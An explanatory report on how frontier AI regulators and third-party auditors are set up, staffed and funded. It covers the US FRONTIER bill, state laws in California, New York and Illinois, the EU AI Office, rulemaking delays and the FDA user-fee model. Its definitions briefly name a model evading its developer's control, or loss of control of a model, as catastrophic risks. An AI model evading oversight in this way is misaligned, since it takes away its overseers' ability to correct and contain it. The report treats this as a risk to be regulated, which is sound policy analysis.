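# Regulating and auditing frontier AI: enforcement power, staff, money and access after an agency is created

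## What a frontier AI regulator and a third-party auditor are meant to do

A frontier AI regulator is a public body with legal power over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It writes rules for them, collects information from them and can order them to change what they do. A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that examines such a company, using information the public does not see, and reports whether its claims about safety and security are true. Laws providing for either are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

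### The basic terms

Most laws identify a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. California, New York and Illinois use the same figure, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An operation count is fairly easy to check, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do. It becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER bill would let the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it, although more efficient training would call for a lower threshold.

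Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instead leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to designate "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, includes any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the best. This definition stays current as the field advances, but someone has to keep measuring which systems perform best.

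A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or started to. The heavier duties usually fall only on large developers. The three states set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Under the FRONTIER bill, a "large" developer is one that, over three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue would not count as large under either definition.

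Large developers have to write a safety framework, their own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. In it, the company states which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which are enough to copy the model). Illinois, California and the FRONTIER bill define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Levi and colleagues give New York's figure as 100 people. The harm must also come about in a listed way, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's evasion of its developer's control. The definition excludes harms such as discrimination and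 job losses.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by giving it a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An audit is broader: Brundage and colleagues define it as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The difference matters because a model can do well in every evaluation while the company protects the model's weights poorly, or while staff use a more capable version internally that no outsider has tested.

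### From rule to penalty

Any regime of this kind depends on a sequence of six steps. The July text of the FRONTIER bill contains all of them, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains the later ones in plain language:

1. Rule: a new official in the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
2. Information: developers open their records, staff and systems to outside assessors, and report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours.
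3. Assessment: for the largest developers, a licensed private body, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), examines the precautions and reports at least every six months.
4. Finding: the IVO names any failure and recommends a remedy. If it concludes that a catastrophe may be imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
5. Order: the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model, provisionally for 45 days or by a final order for 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding.
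6. Penalty: the Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks the rules or disobeys the order.

A weak rule undermines the auditing and enforcement that depend on it. The bill's annual compliance audit, which applies to all large developers, checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can legitimately pass. IVOs have the harder task of judging whether the precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to make that comparison, and two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

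Failures of information and assessment can be harder to notice. An auditor who sees only selected records may write an accurate report about the wrong things, so the bill requires IVOs to describe in their reports any material limit on their access. Developers also change their models and the surrounding software constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true.

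The weak point of Executive Order 14409 is that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, using classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the standing and expertise to catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. The objection seems right, although a mistaken decision does less harm here than it would elsewhere, because the order does not allow it to lead to a mandatory licence or permit.

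Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models in the EU applied from 2 August 2025, but the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those providers, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In the meantime, the Office gave support and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. A lack of enforcement power also weakens the earlier steps of supervision, since a company that expects no order or fine has less reason to hand over an awkward document. The Office can now fine a provider simply for refusing to provide information or access to a model, which it could not do in the first year.

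### Three designs

In one design, the agency does its own inspections. The EU AI Office can demand documents, obtain and test a model, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, seek the model's withdrawal from the market, though it describes dialogue as its preferred first tool. The SAFE AI Act, an American proposal, goes further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its draft text would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. The advantage of this design is that the same body gathers the evidence and acts on it, but that body must employ enough engineers to understand the evidence.

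A second approach leaves the examination to private auditors and has a public body license and supervise them. The FRONTIER bill and the MONITOR Act both take this approach. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December 2026, and it would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. Under the July FRONTIER text, the official in Commerce would license each IVO after reviewing its methods, staff and independence from the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence if, for instance, its methods became obsolete. Illinois has a looser version that requires developers to retain an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but Levi and colleagues mention no licensing body in their summary.

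The remaining design is a government institute that tests models by agreement with their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026) both work this way, and neither can compel a company to take part. PBS News describes CAISSI in *AP sources* (2026) as an independent division of the Commerce Department. An institute can start work without waiting for a statute, and companies may show it things they would hide from an enforcer. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. According to the report, Executive Order 14409 could leave similar gaps if major developers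 decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

The American arrangement is not entirely voluntary. The same analysts note that the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing in the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. A government can evidently pressure a developer outside any published procedure, but the developer and the public then have no rule for predicting when it will do so.

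### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Coverage | Overseer | Outside audit | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | European Commission, through the EU AI Office | No annual audit; the Office can test models itself | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 |
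| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general enforces | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 | Law since 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| New York RAISE Act | Same operation and revenue thresholds, plus more than $100 million in computing costs | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | No | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
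| California SB 53 | Same operation and revenue thresholds as Illinois | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; attorney general enforces | No | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer models the NSA may designate as covered | NSA designates; Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead on the framework | No | In effect since 2 June 2026; participation is voluntary |
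| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes: annual compliance audit for large developers, plus a licensed IVO for very large ones | Bill before the House since July 2026; a revised version exists |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier AI developers | Commerce Department, with CAISSI | Government evaluators do the testing | Outline of 19 November 2026, now a discussion draft |

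No law in force yet requires a developer to undergo an annual outside audit. The first to do so will be Illinois's, starting in 2028. A voluntary agreement may produce audits sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, as the Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

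The federal proposals are moving quickly. PolicyRisk lists the FRONTIER bill as H.R. 9925, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and cosponsored from 23 July by Democrat Lori Trahan. That version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, and its drafters had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. Trahan's revised version no longer tries to override stronger state laws, and by early December Obernolte had not formally joined it. Three House members announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Targeted News Service carried their notice of the draft text on 2 December. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would not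 take effect for 18 months, which they consider far too long.

### An agency or private auditors

Calls for a dedicated agency predate all of these texts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away, and that he wanted independent audits. Representative Ro Khanna of California made a new proposal for a dedicated federal agency in June 2026. The basic argument is that only a public authority can compel a company to open its records or stop using a model, and that the public can hold such an authority to account through its elected representatives. In Jacobs's words, "No industry gets to police itself." The bills in Congress would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department instead of creating a freestanding agency.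 This spares Congress the work of founding a new institution but ties the regulator to a department with many other concerns.

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors. Much of the important information about a model's safety is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret, so a developer cannot earn trust just by publishing more. They also argue that outsiders should not rely on a company's own checks, given the record of self-checking in other industries. Private auditors could verify developers' safety claims without relying entirely on governments to have the expertise, capacity and speed to do so. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, security testers and product laboratories under controlled terms. Brundage and colleagues concede that the supply of competent auditors has to grow fast, and that the top two of their four proposed levels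 of assurance are not yet feasible. Some of them also work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a professional stake in whether private auditing is adopted.

They want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, with standards that need the government's final approval. Private auditing therefore reduces the number of experts the state must employ, but the state still needs some. Before licensing an IVO under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate to the task, from its benchmarks to its way of prescribing remedies. An office without people who could run such an assessment themselves would have trouble making that finding.

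## Turning a statute into a working office

The July text of the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives creates its regulator in one line of the definitions, which defines "Under Secretary" as the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The department's other under secretaries are presidential nominees who need the Senate's approval. The Constitution lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint subordinate officers, so appointment by the Secretary is probably lawful. But no section sets up an office around this official, authorises money for it or exempts it from the usual federal hiring rules, so the official would start with a long list of duties and no staff.

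### The Under Secretary's duties

Much of the work is due within 180 days of enactment:

- Write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, then review them every year.
- Write the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, including conflicts of interest, grounds for revoking a licence, minimum standards for assessments and the secure handling of reports.
- Define when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", which obliges the developer to publish a new transparency report, and when a change to a framework is "material", which obliges it to publish a justification.
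- Open a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and another for large developers' reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only their own staff use.

Other duties continue for as long as the law is in force:

- Review every report that a developer files through those channels.
- License IVOs, and order extra assessments where they are needed.
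- Register large developers each year, collect a fee that covers the cost of registration, and publish the list.
- Receive unredacted copies of documents that developers publish with redactions, and rule within 30 days when an official objects that a redaction in an IVO's report is too broad.
- Reconsider the thresholds for coverage every two years.
- Report to Congress each year on safety incidents, starting by January 2028.
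- Advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

On the default timetable, the office would receive at least ten documents a year about each very large developer: two IVO assessments, two responses to them, four summaries of the risks from internal use, an audit report and a registration statement. There would probably be no more than a dozen such developers, so the volume is manageable. Judging the contents is harder, and a summary of internal risks is useful only if someone at the office can tell when it leaves out something important.

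### What happens if the office is late

The bill would require large developers to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor a year after enactment, whether or not the Under Secretary had issued rules. If the rules were late, companies would write their frameworks from the bill's list of topics, which requires them to identify risk thresholds but doesn't specify where to set them.

The registration rules could put every large developer in breach through no fault of its own. After the first year, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement, in a form that the Under Secretary prescribes, and paid the fee. If the office had not produced the form by then, developers could not comply and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. A sensible government would not collect it, but companies would have to rely on the government's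 discretion.

Delay would do the most damage to independent verification. A very large developer need not retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work. If the licensing rules came out on day 180 and the first licence took another six months, the duty would begin about two years after enactment. Any further delay would postpone it by the same amount. A company that did not want an IVO would therefore benefit from a slow office or a lawsuit that held up the licensing rules.

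### The June draft and the November revision

Seven weeks earlier, the sponsors had instead planned to give the work to the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, the Secretary would have had 60 days to establish the centre in law and three more months to appoint a director. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let the centre charge fees to IVOs and large developers and hire technical experts outside the normal pay rules.

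That plan was better equipped but had its own faults. If the Secretary used all the time allowed, the director would start about 150 days after enactment and have to open the incident-reporting channels 30 days later. Administering the IVO system would be one of the director's 27 duties, which also included listing high-priority occupations for training and developing guidelines for watermarking AI-generated content. The section creating the centre would expire after three years, which is a short horizon for anyone deciding whether to leave a laboratory for a government post.

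One clause in the June draft might have stopped the centre from regulating at all. It barred any government from regulating a company's activity using information that the company gave the centre under the centre's list of duties. Such a restriction suits a voluntary testing body, but the same list included receiving audit results and referring violations to the Attorney General. Read literally, the clause would have made much of that evidence unusable.

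A separate bill would put the testing centre into law without making it a regulator. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science panel approved the bill, also Obernolte's, on 25 June. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the Commerce Department three months from enactment to appoint a director with suitable experience. If Congress passed both this bill and the July FRONTIER text, the department would have one body that tests models and another that regulates their developers. This separation could keep companies willing to talk to the testers, but the two offices would compete for the same few specialists unless the regulator could borrow the centre's.

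In the sponsors' announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI still called the July text by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, while noting flaws he wanted fixed. The U.S. House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. Trahan then revised it on her own. Her version proposes an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head. In a 19 November release carried by Targeted News Service, she announced a new section-by-section summary, with the bill text to follow.

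Creating the office by statute is a clear improvement because Congress can then fund it and people can join its staff. Senate confirmation gives its head more standing with companies and other departments, but it can take a long time. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, opponents in the Senate refused to approve any director until the law changed. The bureau opened in July 2011, and the Senate confirmed its first director two years later. Any deadline that runs from enactment could pass before the office has a confirmed head, so the bill would need to provide for an acting head.

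### How long a federal rule takes

Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's authority in the July text as narrow, but each regulation would still have to go through the standard notice-and-comment process in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. Executive orders also require White House review of significant rules.

| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff write the proposed rule and estimate its costs and benefits | Several months to more than a year |
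| First White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs examines the draft and consults other departments | Up to 90 days, with extensions possible |
| Public comment | The agency publishes the proposal and anyone may respond | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Revision | Staff read the comments, answer the significant ones and change the text | Several months |
| Second White House review | The same office examines the final draft | Up to 90 days, with extensions possible |
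| Publication | The agency issues the final rule and explains its reasons | Takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a major rule |

Two full White House reviews and a 60-day comment period take 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rules and read the comments. A cooperative White House could finish each review in two weeks, and the office could cut the comment period to 30 days, leaving about 120 of the 180 days to draft, analyze and revise three rules at once. An established agency with drafts already written might finish in that time, but an office that spent its first three months finding a head and borrowing office space would not.

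Past rulemaking suggests a longer timetable. In a 2009 study of 16 rules, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they took about four years on average and that the fastest took about one. A closer comparison is the Commerce Department's own rule limiting what chipmakers subsidised under the CHIPS Act of August 2022 could do in China and other countries of concern. A newly created office published the final version in September 2023, 13 months after the Act became law, even though it had billions of dollars and strong political backing.

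Incident reporting rules have taken longer to set up. A March 2022 law required the federal cybersecurity agency to write a rule making operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same period as in the FRONTIER bill. Congress allowed two years for a proposal and another 18 months for the final rule. The agency missed the final deadline, in October 2025, partly because of disputes over which companies and incidents the rule should cover. The FRONTIER bill avoids some of these disputes by defining the companies and incidents itself.

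An agency can sometimes skip the comment stage by showing "good cause" under Section 553, or issue an interim rule that binds at once and revise it after hearing from the public. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly and have generally held that a tight deadline is not enough by itself. Congress could settle the matter by authorising interim rules in the bill. This would be a reasonable risk for the framework requirements, which can build on published state laws and company practice. It would be a poorer idea for IVO licensing, because the methods are immature and the office needs the criticism that public comments provide.

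A more realistic schedule would allow about a year for the framework requirements and at least 18 months for licensing, starting once the office has a head and a core staff.

### The Dodd-Frank deadlines

Regulators missed many of the rulemaking deadlines in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that Congress passed in July 2010. The law firm Davis Polk counted 398 rules that the act required. By mid-July 2013, 279 deadlines had passed and regulators had missed 172 of them, or 62 percent. For 64 of the missed rules, they had not published a proposal. Three years later, about 30 percent of the required rules were still unfinished.

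The comparison with Dodd-Frank is imperfect. That law gave several agencies hundreds of rules to write at once, some of them jointly, whereas FRONTIER gives one official three. But the financial regulators already had thousands of employees, long experience with the companies and established ways of measuring risk, and the new AI office would have none of these.

Publishing a rule did not always end the delay. Dodd-Frank gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 270 days to issue a rule requiring oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The commission adopted one in August 2012, more than a year late. A court struck it down in 2013, Congress overturned its replacement in 2017, and the commission adopted a third version in December 2020. In 2011, a federal appeals court threw out the commission's rule on shareholders' nominations of directors because it found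 the economic analysis inadequate. Agencies responded by taking more care, and therefore more time. An AI office would have the same incentive. It would face opposition from well-funded companies, and the benefits of its rules would be very hard to quantify because they would consist largely of preventing disasters.

Regulators did meet some Dodd-Frank deadlines. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its main mortgage rules on time, in January 2013. Congress had given it a year to set up before it took over its powers, moved staff to it from existing regulators, and guaranteed it money from the Federal Reserve. The mortgage deadline came 18 months after the handover. If the bureau had been late, the statute's mortgage requirements would have taken effect anyway, so the industry had little to gain from delaying the rules. FRONTIER has this kind of backstop for safety frameworks but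 not for IVOs.

### Giving the job to an existing office

The three states with frontier AI laws have avoided building a new agency from scratch. New York's choice, an office inside the Department of Financial Services, comes closest to a conventional regulator. The department already licenses and examines banks and insurers, writes binding rules and charges the industries it supervises for the cost. Since 2017 it has enforced a cybersecurity regulation that requires companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours and certify their compliance every year, so its lawyers and examiners know how to run the kind of system the RAISE Act needs. But they have little experience of testing AI models. The department's power over banks also comes largely from their need for a licence, which frontier developers don't need. The attorney general, rather than the department, would take a developer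 to court.

Illinois relies on its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which can receive an urgent report at night and alert the police, hospitals and federal authorities. Unusually, it also has a nuclear safety division, which the state merged into it in 2003 and whose specialists inspect radioactive materials and monitor power plants. They know how to supervise a dangerous technology, but not frontier AI. The attorney general has litigators and subpoena experience, but needs someone else to explain whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Illinois expects private auditors to supply much of that expertise from 2028.

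California divides the work further. Its Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports, its Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and its attorney general sues violators. None of them has general power to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. This limits what the state can demand, but it also let the law take effect quickly, because requiring companies to publish and follow their own plans takes far less preparation than having an agency decide what a good plan contains. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and developers' duties began about three months later.

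Congress would save the most time by using CAISI, which already tests models and has working relationships with developers, but companies that have cooperated voluntarily might become more guarded. A new office would avoid that problem but would have to recruit staff and write rules at the same time. A sensible compromise would be to lend the new office CAISI staff for its first year, as Congress did with bank regulators' staff for the consumer bureau.

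### Europe's year without enforcement

The EU's AI Office already existed when developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the preparations still ran late. The Office could not enforce the duties until a year later. The Act called for a code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the law, by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. On 18 July it published guidelines on which companies and models the duties covered.

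Over the following year, the office worked with the companies that had signed the code to apply these documents. It told them that it would not treat incomplete implementation in the first year as a breach if they were acting in good faith, and it set up a forum for them to discuss how to apply the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission also recruited a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the office and alert it to systemic risks.

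The delay in fines gave the staff time to learn how the companies worked before they had to build a case against one, but it also meant a year without fines. The contacts between the office and the companies were mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference they made. An American office could get similar benefits at less risk if Congress delayed fines for technical mistakes but kept the reporting duties and emergency powers enforceable from the start.

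### What preemption would do to the state offices

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, matters more when the federal office is late. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have displaced state laws for three years. The sponsors narrowed the clause in July, but it still barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. These are the main tasks of the offices in New York, Illinois and California. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own AI purchases.

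The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws are covered, though the Office of Rep. Trahan named all three states' statutes as targets. If courts agreed that they are covered, the state emergency agencies would lose their incident reports, New York's AI office would lose most of its purpose, and Illinois's annual audits might never begin. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed parts of the bill but noted that preemption had already drawn opposition in June.

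State attorneys general would keep a supporting role. They could opt in to receive reports and sue for civil penalties, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block or suspend theirs. The bill lets them opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but it doesn't require the Under Secretary to write regulations on opting in and sets no deadline. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, states could lack a clear way to take part.

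The case for preemption is that developers would have one set of definitions and one place to send reports, and that no single state would set policy for the country. This assumes that the federal regulator works. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review. The risk is greater because the statute itself bans state duties. If a court struck down only the Under Secretary's rules, the ban would remain, and states could not fill the gap while the office wrote new rules.

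Trahan's November version reduces this danger by leaving stronger state laws in place, but it causes some duplicate reporting. Congress could also keep the July clause but postpone it until the federal rules are in force and the first IVO has a licence. Developers would then have a reason to want the new office to succeed quickly, because they would face separate state regimes until it did.

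## Paying for the regulator

The July text of the FRONTIER bill authorises no money for its regulator, and CAISSI, the testing centre whose staff the regulator might borrow, has little to spare. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That ratio puts UK AISI's budget at around $80 million a year. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends roughly sixty times as much on its institute relative to national income.

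The EU AI Office's funding is harder to compare because the reported figure is a starting fund, not a yearly budget. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at €46.5 million, then about $55 million, and said UK AISI had begun with £100 million, also a starting fund. Spread over two years, the European sum would be about $27 million a year, still well above CAISI's allocation.

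The three bodies also do different work. The EU AI Office has more than 100 responsibilities under the AI Act and supervises companies as well as testing models. UK AISI is a research organisation without regulatory duties. Its parent department, DSIT, says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute also gives some of its money to outside researchers, and puts its grant funding at over £15 million. CAISI can draw on colleagues elsewhere in its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the fiscal year 2026 funding agreement as directing at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that to the centre. So $10 million understates what the US government spends on studying AI, though the centre itself could receive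 less than $10 million.

### Authorised and appropriated money

Congress normally acts twice before a federal agency can spend money. An authorisation sets up a programme and often names the sum Congress may provide for it. Sponsors like to announce this sum, but the agency can spend only what Congress provides in an appropriation, which usually covers one year and lets the agency draw money from the Treasury.

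Roll Call reported that Obernolte's bill to put the testing centre into law would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the appropriation for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Even if the amendment had become law, the centre would still have had to wait for the appropriations committees to provide the money.

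These committees often run late. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the bill that funds the Commerce Department, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. Congress usually covers such gaps with a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding and generally forbids new programmes. An established agency can keep operating under such a law, but an office created over the summer might have no money until the full-year bill passed.

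### Three sources of funds

Annual appropriations suit a small office because they are simple to administer and leave elected representatives in control, but they also make its budget an easy political target. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, partly because it said the agency had funded a "radical climate agenda". MeriTalk reported that a House panel refused and raised the budget by nearly $123 million. A regulator that had just fined a popular company might have fewer defenders than NIST did.

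Under a fee for service, a company pays for a particular piece of work, such as testing a model or reviewing a licence application. The registration fee in the FRONTIER bill is an example. Income from these fees varies with the number of applications, but the regulator has to pay its staff every month. The fees also leave much of a regulator's work unfunded, because companies don't request work such as investigations of their own safety incidents.

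A levy divides the regulator's total cost among the companies it oversees, whether or not they ask it for anything. The money can pay for investigations, research and the drafting of rules. In AI, the weakness of a levy is that few companies would pay it, and any one of them could cause a funding crisis by withholding its share.

### Drug-review fees since 1992

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest record of relying on industry money. In 1991 it took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients went without treatments. Drug makers had opposed earlier proposals for fees that would have replaced public funding. They accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because the money would pay for additional reviewers and the FDA would commit to deadlines. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months. In 2008 the agency's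 goal was to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

The authority to collect fees lasts five years at a time. Congress renewed it in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022, and it expires on 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a written agreement on performance goals, and patient groups, consumer groups and the public can comment. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) notes that Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged.

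Industry fees covered 7 percent of the costs of the FDA's drug-review programme in fiscal year 1993 and 75 percent in 2023. In 2025 the FDA spent $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from appropriations on the programme, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, so industry paid about 77 percent. That total is about 175 times CAISSI's budget.

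The law is meant to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect fees only if its general appropriation and its spending of public money on drug review both stay at or above their 1997 levels, adjusted for inflation. The minimum for drug review was $288 million in 2025. But the minimum does not rise when the programme expands, so fees have paid for nearly all the growth. A similar rule for an AI regulator should set the public contribution as a percentage of total funding.

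The FDA has also changed how it raises the money. Until 2017, a third came from application fees and the rest from annual charges on factories and products. Now 20 percent comes from application fees and 80 percent from an annual fee on each approved product. Application income has been erratic since the pandemic, falling short of its target in 2024 and recovering in 2025. The FDA pools everything it collects, so a company's application fee does not pay for a particular reviewer's time.

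Congress at first restricted the fees to work done between a company's application and the FDA's decision. Later renewals let the agency spend them on early drug development and on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI regulator whose fees paid only for tests before release would likewise need other money to monitor how models behave in use.

The five-year renewal also puts the agency's fee funding at risk each time the authority is due to expire. In 2022, Congress did not renew it until the end of September, just before the old authority expired. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reported that the agency drew on its reserves at the start of the new fiscal year and pleaded with companies to pay promptly.

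### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of how the deadlines might have affected drug safety. They compared 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with the other 216 in their sample, all approved between 1993 and 2004. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA requires. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline had such problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. The comparison rests on only 21 drugs with problems, 14 of them approved near a deadline.

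The FDA disputed the data and the conclusion. It said its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Another official had told managers they could miss a deadline if necessary. In July Carpenter published corrected figures after conceding that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, though he said the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported new rates of 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for 226 others. The correction reduced the gap from more than fourfold to threefold.

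One explanation is that reviewers were rushed. Another is that drugs with ambiguous evidence take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline. The raw percentages cannot show which explanation is right, because the comparison group mixes drugs that the FDA approved quickly with drugs for which it missed the deadline. Carpenter accepted that nobody could show that two more months would have changed any particular decision.

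Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with a larger dataset in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and, again, that the approvals among them had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli contested the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study. The bunching seems well established, while the harm to patients is plausible but unproven.

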